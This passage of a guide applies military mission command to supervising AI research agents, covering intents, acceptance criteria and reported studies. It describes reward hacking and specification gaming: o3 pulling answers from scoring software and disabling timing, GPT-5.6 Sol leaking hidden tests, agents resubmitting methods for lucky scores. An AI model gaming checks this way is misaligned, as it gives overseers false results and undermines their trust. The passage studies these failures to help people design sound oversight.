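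The American strategist John Boyd described such an agreement as a mission contract. *Auftragstaktik for Whole Foods* explains that superior and subordinate agree on what is achievable with the available resources, and the subordinate then needs no further approval. The mathematics agent that drafts a plan and waits for the researcher to approve it already gives a kind of backbrief. In day-to-day work, the Army also lets subordinates report what they intend to do and go ahead unless the commander forbids it. This would suit agents that work overnight, but only if someone reads the reports, because a lack of objection to an unread report doesn't show consent.

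### The same instruction written three ways

Suppose that the team in the invented project on near-duplicate pages has a collection of 10 billion words. It could give its agent a detailed order:

> Remove near-duplicates with our script at a similarity threshold of 0.8. Train a small model on the original collection and another on the cleaned collection, one pass each. Repeat from three random starting points. Report the scores by Friday.

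It could also set a bare metric:

> By Friday, improve the collection so that a small model gains at least one point on the held-out test.

Or it could write an intent:

> Purpose: Our next large model will train on a fixed amount of text. We must decide whether to remove near-duplicates from the collection first. End state: By Friday, we can base the decision on an estimate of how much this helps, with its uncertainty. A clear finding that it doesn't help is also a success. Limits: Use only text from this collection and at most 2,000 GPU-hours. If you can't make a fair comparison within these limits, stop and tell us why.

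On Tuesday, the agent finds that removing near-duplicates leaves only 7 billion words. One pass through the cleaned collection would therefore give a model 30% less training than one pass through the original, which would make the comparison unfair.

Under the detailed order, the agent can still do everything it was told. It trains each model for one pass and reports that cleaning lowered the score by 0.4 points. A careful agent would warn that the models received unequal amounts of training, but it has no authority to fix the problem. If the team reads only the scores, it will conclude that cleaning is harmful.

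An agent given only the metric treats the shortage of text as just another obstacle to a higher score, so it replaces the missing 3 billion words with encyclopedia articles from another source. The score rises by 1.3 points and the agent meets its target, but nobody has learned whether duplicates matter.

The intent rules out the encyclopedia, but the agent still has to decide whether a fair comparison gives both models one pass through their data or the same number of words. An instruction to treat both data sets alike except for duplicates could be read to allow either. The agent decides based on the purpose of the comparison. Because the next model will train on a fixed amount of text, it trains both models on 7 billion words, using a random sample of the original collection. It finds a gain of 0.6 points, give or take 0.3, and reports how it departed from its plan.

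A real agent might instead overlook the sentence about the fixed amount of text, or ask for help under any of the three instructions. Checking whether an intent has been met also takes more work, because a person has to decide whether an estimate is good enough to act on, while a script can check for a one-point gain.

Detailed orders are still useful when several pieces of work have to fit together, which is why the Army controls an air assault more tightly than a pursuit. Ten agents that each run part of one comparison need identical settings, even though a fixed workflow held back Anthropic's agents when they were looking for new methods. A team can also combine the two approaches by writing an intent and fixing only the settings that must be the same for every agent.

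### How often subordinates understand the intent

Mission command depends on subordinates interpreting the intent as the commander meant it. The experiment associated with Shattuck and Woods (2000), *Communication of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems*, tested whether they do in four active U.S. Army battalions. Shattuck gives the details in *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence*.

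Each battalion commander received an order to defend an area and prepare to counterattack. He and his staff had a week to write the battalion's order, including his intent. Four company commanders in each battalion then had a week to write their own orders, which they briefed back to him. They believed the whole exercise was practice in writing orders.

The investigator then wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In one, the companies could not complete their missions but could still achieve the battalion commander's larger aim. In the other, they had succeeded easily and had to decide what to do next. The intent contained enough information to guide a response to either report. Each battalion commander first said what he expected his company commanders to do, and later compared their decisions with his answers.

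The 16 company commanders made 32 decisions, and the battalion commanders judged that 17 of them (53%) matched their intent. In three of those 17, the company commander had misread the situation and made the right decision by coincidence. In another three, the decision was substantially different, but the battalion commander accepted it because his subordinate was "thinking along the right lines". Without these six, 11 of the 32 decisions (34%) matched.

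With only 32 decisions, a match rate of 53% would be compatible with a true rate from about 36% to 69%, even if all the decisions had been independent. The uncertainty is larger than that because each company commander made two decisions and only four battalion commanders set the standard. The experiment also measured agreement, not quality, so a company commander's decision could be better than his superior's and still count as a mismatch. And there was no comparison group without an intent, so the results don't show how much the intent helped.

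The reasons for the mismatches are at least as useful as the rate. Unsuccessful company commanders generally didn't refer to the intent. Some ignored information they had received, waited for more, or kept to their assigned mission after events had made it pointless. Some disagreed with their battalion commander about what terms such as "delay" meant. The company commanders had served under their battalion commanders for between one week and 21 months, but those who had served longer did not clearly do better. Shattuck points out that an intent becomes important only when the battle departs from the plan, and by then the situation the commander had in mind has changed.

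This suggests that in a backbrief, a supervisor should also ask a research agent what it would do if its plan failed. The company commanders had explained their plans, but about half of their later decisions still missed the intent. In the example, she could ask, "What will you do if cleaning removes a third of the text?" She should write down her own answer before she reads the agent's, or she may judge it as generously as the battalion commanders did. These questions are for before the work starts. Questioning an agent during a run is a different check with its own problems.

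### Where the doctrine fails in practice

Commanders don't always give subordinates the freedom described in the doctrine. Before the 2019 revision, General Townsend, who led the Army's training and doctrine command, said that many soldiers found mission command "confusing or insincere". The U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command* reports that senior leaders partly blamed mandatory training, which left junior leaders few chances to lead. The Army had also used "mission command" to mean a philosophy, a set of functions and a system. A laboratory could make a similar mistake by telling agents to use their judgment but rewarding only improvements in a score.

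Sigg found that senior German officers consistently used *Auftragstaktik* to go well beyond their orders. By the Second World War, some justified operations they preferred by claiming to follow their orders "to destroy the enemy", a purpose so broad that almost any operation could fit it. "Improve the model" would likewise let a research agent justify almost any work, so an intent needs a specific end state as well as a purpose.

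Hill and Niemi (2017), in *The Trouble with Mission Command*, argue that delegation is only one way to command and that armies should not assume it is the best. The Macedonian phalanx, for instance, worked because nobody inside it made independent decisions. Hill and Niemi think real understanding of a situation is rare and that giving more people authority doesn't make it more common. They would give each decision to whoever can make the best choice in time, whether that person is at the front or far behind it.

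They list conditions that favor central control, such as severe consequences of failure, complex problems, costly learning and a small number of operations. Fast decisions, changing circumstances, poor communications and many simultaneous operations favor delegation. By these criteria, an agent could decide how to run forty cheap experiments, while people should decide whether the results justify an expensive training run. A research program can therefore move from delegation to close control without changing its goal, and the brief should specify when this happens.

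### Which conditions hold for AI agents

Several writers have applied the doctrine to AI agents, mostly for military use. Hepworth and colleagues want armed forces to aim for "meaningful human command" rather than direct control of autonomous machines, so that a person sets the intent and the machine acts within it. *Synthesized Command & Control* proposes building the commander's intent and operational constraints into the AI system. In *First contact*, rob137 (2026), a former British Army intelligence soldier, recommends stating the end state, resources and constraints in everyday work with agents, because micromanagement doesn't scale. These are proposals and personal accounts, and no controlled study seems to have compared intents with detailed orders for research agents.

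Hepworth and colleagues rate how well the principles of mission command apply to machines. Competence and risk acceptance get a "Yes", mutual trust a "No", and shared understanding, intent, orders and initiative a "Yes and No". Hepworth and colleagues did not test these ratings, which date from 2020, before today's language-model agents existed. The "Yes" for risk acceptance is doubtful because it is based on a machine's ability to quantify risk. An agent can estimate a 20% chance that an experiment will waste its budget, but someone responsible for the money still has to accept that chance.

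Agents only partly meet the condition of shared training. They know the general language of research, but they haven't shared the team's earlier projects and failures. Even officers, who attend the same schools and learn the same vocabulary, disagreed about a common term in the experiment. A team can make up for some of this by defining its terms and giving examples of past decisions. It can then check whether the agent understood them by asking about failed plans.

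Testing can replace earned trust in one direction, from commander to subordinate. A commander trusts subordinates because he has seen them work, and people can likewise gain confidence in an agent from its record. However, success on hard tasks doesn't guarantee success on easy ones. Nichols (2026), a U.S. Air Force cyber officer who runs dozens of agents as a hobby, illustrates this in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* with METR's results for Claude Mythos Preview. The model solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but failed twice on a ten-second task. A team therefore needs evidence for the kind of work it wants to delegate, and new evidence when it changes the model.

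Such evidence takes time to collect. Suppose a supervisor writes 59 varied situations in which a plan fails, and the agent's choice matches hers in every one. She can be about 95% confident that the agent would choose differently from her in fewer than 5% of similar situations, because 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.05. At five minutes per situation, the test takes her about five hours, as long as she spent on the whole invented project under direction review. It is worthwhile if she uses the agent for many projects, but probably not for a single one.

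Soldiers take initiative more readily when they trust their commander to stand by them after an honest mistake. This trust has no real equivalent in research agents, which don't need such reassurance, but a brief can serve part of the same purpose by stating that a well-supported negative result counts as a success.

Accountability does not transfer to an agent at all. The U.S. Army lets commanders delegate authority but not responsibility, and subordinates answer to their commanders for how they use that authority. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) makes the related point that delegation in software involves assigning responsibility and authority as well as dividing up the work. Nichols observes that an organization can retrain, relieve or punish a person who fails, whereas an agent has no career to lose. He concludes that the commander who deployed the agent takes on the share of responsibility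 a human subordinate would have carried. He would keep records of the model version, the orders, the tasks agents gave one another and every human intervention. These records help explain a failure later, but they do not replace a named person who is accountable for it.

Agents don't share the risk either. Soldiers who misread an order may die, and researchers who publish a false result may lose their reputation. An agent loses nothing when it makes a mistake, and no test can change that. A penalty during training might make it more careful, but would then be one more score to satisfy. Nichols also warns that agents built on the same model can fail together. A thousand copies of one model might all misread an order in the same way, while an army can hope that a thousand officers won't.

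Some limits on initiative are easier to enforce on agents than on soldiers. Software can cap an agent's spending or block its access to a data set, while no general can make disobedience impossible. But software cannot determine whether a new experiment still serves the program's purpose. Agents can also show too little initiative, like the one that kept proposing small variations for weeks after progress had slowed.

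Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, argues that initiative and interpretation make human judgment ineffective wherever agents use them. For example, an agent ordered to maintain air superiority over an area would choose its own subgoals and reorder them as the situation changed. She concludes that armed forces cannot justifiably use some agents of this kind in decisions about lethal force. Mistakes in research are usually easier to correct, because people can repeat an experiment before they rely on its result.

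The same shift in judgment still happens in research. In the example, the agent decided that a fair comparison meant equal numbers of words, and the reported gain depended on that choice. Nobody had foreseen the shortage of text, so it might never have come up in the backbrief. The limits in the intent should therefore require the agent to report any change to the comparison at the top of its summary. If the budget allows, the agent should also give the result under the original plan, so the supervisor can see how much the change mattered.

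## Writing milestones and acceptance criteria

The commander's intent in the near-duplicates project required the agent to deliver an estimate good enough to base a decision on, and a person had to judge whether it had done so. Writing an acceptance criterion lets people make part of that judgment before anyone has a result to defend. A script can often do the checking, but it checks only what someone thought to write down.

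### The parts of a criterion

The first milestone in the near-duplicates project was a gain of at least one point on a held-out test by Friday. That gives a measure, a threshold, a test and a deadline. It doesn't say what else must stay intact, who computes the score or what the team will do with the answer. A fuller version could look like this:

| Part | In the near-duplicates project |
|---|---|
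| Measure | Difference in score between models trained on equal amounts of cleaned and original text |
| Threshold | The whole 95% interval lies above 0.2 points |
| Held-out test | Questions the agent never sees, scored once, at the end |
| What must not get worse | Scores on computer code fall by no more than 0.3 points |
| Who computes the score | The team's own script, from the trained models |
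| Deadline | Friday, or 2,000 GPU-hours if the agent uses them up sooner |
| Decision | Pass: clean the next collection. Clear failure: leave it alone. Interval includes 0.2: pay for more repeats |

The threshold should depend on the decision the result will inform. Suppose the computing power needed for cleaning could instead add 0.2 points through longer training. Cleaning is then worthwhile if it adds more than that. In the agent's fair comparison, cleaning added 0.6 points, give or take 0.3, which passes because even the low end of 0.3 is above 0.2. This result would have failed the original threshold of one point, although the team could have used it.

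The agent should also get few chances at the final test. Suppose it tries forty cleaning scripts, none of which has any effect, and scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. On average, the best of the forty will show a gain of about 0.65 points. Hiding the questions doesn't prevent this if the agent learns its score after every attempt. The team can let the agent tune on one set of questions and then score only its chosen script on another. A commenter on *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* used this arrangement with Claude and told it that the final, hidden set was its true goal and the visible scores were only proxies.

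### Exams and gates

Research funders wrote such tests for people long before research agents existed. George Heilmeier, who ran the U.S. defense research agency DARPA from 1975 to 1977, drew up eight questions for anyone proposing a program. DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* asks what the team is trying to do, how people do it today, what is new in the approach, who cares, what the risks are, how much it will cost and how long it will take. The eighth asks for the mid-term and final "exams" that will check for success. ARPA-H (2024), the corresponding agency for health research, adds a question about cost, accessibility and user experience, so that a treatment few people can use doesn't look like a full success.

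The questions call for an exam but don't specify what happens to a team that fails it. In a go/no-go review, the funder pays for the next phase only if the team has met the conditions set for the last one. Companies developing products often use a similar system called stage-gate, in which managers at each gate continue the project, stop it, put it on hold or send it back for more work. These procedures assume that a team takes each exam once or twice, but a research agent can take one a hundred times over a weekend. Its criterion therefore needs stricter rules about attempts and hidden data.

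### Ten alignment failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) applied nearly every part of such a criterion in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which Anthropic released in August 2026. They tested whether Claude agents could train bad behavior out of small language models. For each of ten failures, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents read the literature, proposed a method, trained the target model for about half an hour on one chip, and sent the trained model to a separate program for scoring.

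The measure was the share of the gap to a perfect score that a method closed:

closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before).

Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each. A model that improves from 0.5 to 0.8, for example, has closed 60% of its gap to 1.0. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 60% but the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore couldn't make up for a neglected benchmark by doing well on the others, which mattered because methods tuned on a single benchmark didn't generalize.

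The agents were not allowed to train the target on their own answers or on those of any larger model. Without this rule, an agent could have trained the target to imitate Claude, which would have revealed little about new training methods. Another copy of Claude read every method's code before it ran. Each agent also had to describe its method in a short paper before it saw any results, so it couldn't invent the reasoning afterwards.

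For the held-out test, Chen and colleagues chose a benchmark that tested for the same failure with different material. The deception test, for example, still involved lying under pressure rather than lying on instruction, which may need a different fix. The agents knew a hidden benchmark existed, but the operating system blocked their access to it.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
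|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the goal | 96% |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false when pressured | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
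| Power seeking | Acts covertly or harmfully to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to the user's stated belief | 26% |

These figures are probably somewhat too high, because they come from the benchmarks the agents were optimizing and each is the best of between 44 and 221 attempts. The withheld benchmarks are better evidence, and on those the top method beat the original model for all ten failures. Chen and colleagues used the withheld scores to select methods for two further tests. The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and they helped in almost all audits with Petri, a tool that generates conversations to provoke bad behavior. Petri was the only test that played no part in the selection.

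The study set no threshold for success, so closing 26% of the gap and closing 96% both count as mitigating a failure. That is reasonable in an experiment testing what agents can do, but a team deciding whether to release a model would have to say in advance how much sycophancy it will accept.

### What the tests let through

The capability check tested every trained model on general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction-following. A method failed if the 95% interval of any score lay entirely below the original model's interval. This threshold was loose. All ten reported methods passed, even though the full report's appendix shows that instruction-following fell for all ten, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, and mathematics fell by 10 points in the reward-hacking run. Anthropic writes that the methods improved the benchmarks "without degrading capabilities", but the wording in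 the web version of the report, "largely preserving general capability", is more accurate.

The check missed these drops because the samples were small and the rule was lenient. If a model follows 70% of instructions, a test with 200 prompts has a confidence interval of about six points on either side. Two such intervals overlap unless the scores are almost 13 points apart. By the same rule, catching a drop of three points would take about 3,600 prompts. Testing the difference between the scores directly would have flagged drops of around nine points even with 200 prompts, and might well have rejected half the winning methods. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that capability is unchanged.

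A team that says "capabilities must not get worse" has to decide how large a drop it wants to catch, then choose a sample size that can detect it. Otherwise, the sample size determines how small a drop the team can catch.

The criteria left out other harms entirely. The study didn't measure political bias, for example, or any capability beyond the three it tested. It couldn't cover failures too rare or too new to have a benchmark. It also didn't test whether the improvements survive further reinforcement learning, which matters because a developer may keep training a model after fixing it.

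A separate experiment used a much larger model and stricter acceptance criteria. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. A method did not pass if it significantly worsened any of the ten failures, made the model more aware of being tested, or made it refuse more harmless requests. After about 60 hours, the best method had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Petri had been an independent test for the small models, but it was not one here because the agent optimized Petri scores directly.

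Monitoring found cheating attempts in 39 of 1,601 transcripts (2.4%). In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. One of these reruns reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none became a reported method. The monitor was another copy of the model it was checking, so 2.4% is best treated as a minimum.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. Each person had up to eight hours. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

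However, the researchers submitted one written idea, which someone else implemented, and they never saw a score or had a chance to improve the idea. The agents' result was the best of about 150 scored methods, and picking the best would favor the agents even if their ideas were no better on average. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and improved the safety score, but the researchers couldn't run the check and adjust their method as the agents could.

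The choice of comparison also makes a large difference. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while the six human ideas averaged 20%. But Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human idea. Chen and colleagues see the result as support for a division of labor in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find. They don't treat it as a direct comparison.

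The low cost of searching strengthens that case. Five agents working for 48 hours at about $4 an hour each cost about $960 in model usage, excluding the cost of chips, while eight hours of one researcher's time costs $1,200.

Starting from human ideas didn't help. Thirty runs that began with one did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction, and giving five agents five different human ideas made no difference. In Anthropic's earlier study of weak-to-strong supervision, however, a team of nine agents did better when each had a different, vague suggestion. The agents in the later study all started with a literature survey, which may already have given them enough variety. Those given a human idea also had to implement it faithfully before changing it. At least where a good score and a good survey exist, people may contribute more by improving the criterion than by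 suggesting methods.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's "automated research intern" was a much less precise milestone. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* traces the deadline to October 2025, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted an intern-level research assistant by September 2026. On September 6, OpenAI announced that "according to our measurements" it had reached the goal. It defined an intern as a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out that OpenAI set the goal, defined it, measured its own performance and announced the result.

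An outsider can check that the announcement came on time and can read the definition. The published statistics on agent use make it plausible that the system does a good deal of research work. But OpenAI's report gives no list of tasks, no required success rate and no limit on human help. The word "can" in the definition fits a system that completes one such task in ten as well as one that completes nine in ten. In the report, over half of successful tasks needed an intervention, but that figure covers work of four to eight hours, while the definition extends to several days.

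Even the name of the milestone has varied. In March, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) described the target as an "autonomous" intern. By September, the target was an "automated" intern working under human direction. The difference may only be loose wording, but without a written test, an outsider can't tell whether the standard changed.

A version that others could check might use 50 unpublished tasks that each took a researcher two to five days. An outside group would choose and grade them, and the system would pass if it completed at least 30 with at most one intervention each. OpenAI might not want to show outsiders its internal research, but an evaluator bound by confidentiality could still publish the pass rate. The milestone would also need to specify what reaching it permits or requires. OpenAI doesn't say this in its report,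 though it has named its next target, an automated researcher by March 2028.

Anthropic graded its own work in the August study too. But in this case it released the code and benchmarks, and the ten main experiments used openly available models, so outsiders can repeat them, though not the experiment on the early version of Opus 4.8.

### When agents write the test

In both cases, people at least decided what success meant. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a system that can also take over this step. In its autonomous mode, a person supplies a goal in plain text, such as finding an open problem whose best known answer a program can check exactly, then improving on that answer. One agent chooses the problem and writes the task, including a program (the verifier) that scores solutions.

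Three checks replace human approval of the verifier and confirmation of the result:

- Software that the agents can't change runs the verifier on at least four cases with known outcomes.
- A second agent confirms that the problem is still open and tries to construct invalid solutions that the verifier accepts.
- After the search, a third agent writes its own checker from the problem statement, without seeing the verifier, and evaluates the best solution.

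Ganesan ran this mode three times, which cost $27.42 in total. In the first run, the agent chose a problem about error-correcting codes and cited a recent paper for the record of 215 words. The second agent found a public code with 223 words and rejected the task. Without that check, the system could have rediscovered a known code and announced it as a new record. All three runs only matched the existing records.

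In the second run, the agent made a scoring error that the checks don't cover. The task was to design a network that sorts 31 inputs with as few comparisons as possible, and the record was 180. The agent entered the two ends of the scoring range in the wrong order, so larger networks scored higher. A standard network with 186 comparisons received 1.0, and the record received 0.455. A new record of 179 would have received 0.364, and the system would have left it out of its final report.

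None of the checks caught the mistake. The software tested whether the verifier gave the right values, but not whether better values earned higher scores. The second agent assumed that the range worked as intended. The agent that wrote the final report noticed an inconsistent number but not its cause. The third agent's check couldn't have caught the mistake, because it only confirmed the size and validity of the network it received. The mistake did no damage, since the search never found a network with 179 comparisons.

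People also reverse scores by mistake, as Ganesan did in an earlier chip-design task, though he noticed before the search began. When agents write the test, a person should at least rank a few known solutions by hand and compare that ranking with the scores. This takes minutes and tests whether the score agrees with the goal, which the automatic checks largely did not test.

Ganesan's system also depends on problems that a program can check exactly. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that alignment research includes many fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, and that automating them could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone. In three case studies from *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, agents working to raise a score often misunderstood the spirit of the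 task. On fuzzy tasks, an agent could write a verifier that passes all three checks and still measures the wrong thing.

### When progress doesn't look like progress

A milestone partway through a program usually measures whether the work has come closer to the final goal. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) argues that for ambitious goals, this measure can mislead the search. Its example is the Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart. To escape, you first have to push them together, which looks like getting more stuck. Scoring each move by the distance between the fingers would therefore rule out the necessary first step.

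One test of the idea used simulated robots in a maze. An evolutionary algorithm repeatedly selected the most successful robot controllers and varied them to produce the next generation. In one version, success meant getting close to the exit, and the search tended to get stuck in dead ends near it. The other version, called novelty search, ignored the exit and rewarded robots for reaching places that earlier robots had not. It took significantly fewer attempts to find a controller that reached the exit. With simulated two-legged robots, novelty search also produced controllers that walked significantly further than those selected for walking.

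*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) describes Picbreeder, a website where users evolved pictures by choosing variants they liked and could continue from any picture that others had published. Some results looked like cars, butterflies or faces. Their immediate ancestors usually looked like something else, and users had kept those ancestors for other reasons. When researchers made the finished pictures the explicit target, the same algorithm couldn't effectively evolve them again.

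For research agents, the problem is the keep-or-discard rule, which undoes every change that doesn't raise the score immediately. An intermediate milestone that requires a higher score applies the same rule to a whole line of work. However, the evidence from simulated robots doesn't transfer directly to research. A simulated robot can try thousands of controllers with little compute, and it is easy to tell whether it has reached a new part of a maze. A research program may be able to run only a hundred experiments, and an agent can produce endless variations that are new but useless. Lehman and Stanley themselves say that novelty search is not a panacea.

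Chen and colleagues tested a mild novelty requirement with research agents. In two extra runs, an agent could use a method only if another model judged it sufficiently novel. The winning methods scored at least as well on the optimized benchmarks as those from ordinary runs. In the Petri audits, the novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. Two runs are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that requiring novelty need not lower the final score.

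A program can also keep its final test strict and its intermediate tests loose. In the maze experiment, for example, novelty search ignored the exit, but a controller succeeded only if it reached the exit. One of Ganesan's agents did something similar while looking for a shallower circuit to prepare a state used in quantum error correction. It measured progress by counting the qubits (quantum bits) still entangled with others, which allowed more paths to a solution than the obvious measure, counting the qubits not yet in a particular state. Four earlier attempts had returned the starting circuit unchanged. This attempt produced a circuit with 44 two-qubit gates in six layers, and exact checks confirmed that it worked. The best published circuits needed 44 gates in eight layers or 45 in seven.

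However, the loose score must not count toward the final result. In another of Ganesan's problems, a formula gave partial credit for near misses, and an unconfirmed candidate outscored a confirmed solution. Rules about hidden data and about things that must not get worse should also stay strict throughout, because breaking them, even temporarily, does not help reach the goal.

An intermediate milestone can therefore require evidence instead of a higher score. "By the end of the second week, test three mechanisms that differ in kind, report every result, and say what would have to be true for the best one to reach the goal" is a loose test that an agent can still fail. If it does, people should review the direction before deciding whether to stop the program. Nobody can tell in advance which detours will help, so the team should also limit the resources they get, for example by giving a quarter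 of the computing budget to work that has not yet raised the score.

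## How research agents meet a criterion without doing the research

An agent can satisfy an acceptance criterion without doing the research. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines its title term as behavior that meets the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of its examples, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm raised that face by flipping the red block over instead of stacking it.

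More capable agents can make this worse, because they may find loopholes that weaker agents miss. A research program can't simply forbid surprising solutions, because it needs some of them. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo astonished human experts with a move that turned out to be excellent. Krakovna and colleagues place that move and the flipped block on one spectrum, and know of no objective way to separate novel solutions from gaming. Somebody therefore has to look at how a surprising result came about.

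### When a measure becomes a target

The popular form of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart made a narrower remark about monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with the broader wording and Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it.

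Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms behind it:

- Regressional: whoever selects the highest score also selects for lucky errors in the score.
- Extremal: the score tracks the goal among ordinary results but not among extreme ones. Removing more near-duplicates may improve a text collection until the script starts deleting different pages that share a template.
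- Causal: an action raises the score without affecting the goal. Careful research may produce longer reports, but padding a report doesn't make the research careful.
- Adversarial: someone with a different goal works on the score.

An incentive is enough to produce adversarial Goodhart effects. Manheim and Garrabrant recount the story, possibly a legend, that the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people began breeding cobras. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) could set adversarial effects aside because its models were not capable enough to manipulate their scores deliberately, but today's research agents are.

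There are at least five ways an agent can meet a criterion without doing the research. The project on near-duplicate pages could have gone wrong in any of them.

| Route | In the near-duplicates project | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a flawed test | The scoring script counts blank answers as correct, so the agent trains the model to leave hard questions blank | Reading some of the model's answers |
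| Selecting a lucky result | The agent trains forty equivalent models from different starting points and submits the best | Training the winner again |
| Tuning to the held-out test | The agent submits many cleaning scripts and learns from each score which questions the test contains | New questions, used once |
| Narrowing the claim | Cleaning doesn't help overall, so the agent reports that it helps with geography | A list of every comparison the agent made |
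| Influencing the grader | The agent learns that the model grading its report likes long discussions of limitations, and adds one | A different grader |

### Exploiting a flawed test

The best-documented early cases come from METR's tests of OpenAI's model o3. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) describes a task that asked o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip and compared the program's output with a known correct answer. o3's program searched the scoring software while that software was running, found the answer and returned it. It also disabled a step that the scorer needed to measure time, so it seemed to finish almost instantly.

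METR detected cheating in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a broad collection of software tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, and o3 cheated in every run of one of those tasks. The most likely explanation is that o3 could read the entire scoring function on RE-Bench, though the tasks were also harder and the surrounding software was different. Showing an agent the scoring script to clarify the criterion may therefore also reveal loopholes.

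Clearer instructions barely helped on one task where METR tested several additions to the prompt, with 20 runs each. o3 still planned to cheat in most runs when told to solve the task as intended or not to cheat, and in 14 of 20 when the prompt presented the work as helping scientists, with real consequences. o3 could also recognize the problem, since it answered "no" all ten times METR asked whether one of its plans followed the user's intention. In some cases, then, a gap in the brief did not cause the cheating, and filling the gap would not have prevented it.

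Some agents cheat less often. In *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a one-week student replication, seven of ten runs looked like genuine attempts. Kirgis and colleagues saw no significant reward hacking in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). The rate seems to depend heavily on the model, the task and the prompt, so a low rate in one project is weak evidence that the rate will be low in another.

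### What counts as a success

Cheating also makes it hard to say what an agent can do. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the test had over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

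METR defines cheating as raising the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task prohibits. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

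| How METR counts a cheating attempt | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest because the estimates treat cheating differently. Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks, 30 of them by cheating. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if it counts as success, and 43% (30 out of 70) if the team discards those 30 tasks. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the agent couldn't have solved any of those tasks honestly, and counting it as success assumes that it could have solved all of them. Discarding the tasks avoids choosing between these assumptions, but when METR did this, it lost its data for several of its most informative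 long tasks.

METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond its competitors. A research program that uses a success rate as a milestone will rarely have so much other evidence, so its criterion should state in advance how to count cheating. Counting it as failure is a sensible default when testing whether a method works, but may lead the team to underestimate a model when testing whether it could be dangerous.

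### The arithmetic of lucky results

An agent can also raise its score without breaking any rule, by trying often and keeping the best result. Suppose that it makes *n* submissions of the same true quality *q*, and that each score contains an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The expected best score is

E[best] = *q* + σ · *n* ∫ *x* φ(*x*) Φ(*x*)^(*n*−1) d*x*,

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ(*x*) is the probability of a value below *x*. For *x* to be the largest error, one of the *n* errors has to take that value and the other *n* − 1 have to be smaller, which is where the power of Φ comes from.

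The expected gain from luck grows slowly with the number of submissions *n*, roughly as σ√(2 ln *n*). This approximation overstates the gain. For 150 submissions it gives 3.17σ, whereas the exact value is about 2.65σ. DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, recommend against using it unless *n* is "fantastically large". *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives exact values for ordinary values of *n*. The last column below applies them to a judge whose scores for the same text have a standard deviation of 0.5 points.

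| Submissions of the same text | Expected gain in units of σ | Expected gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
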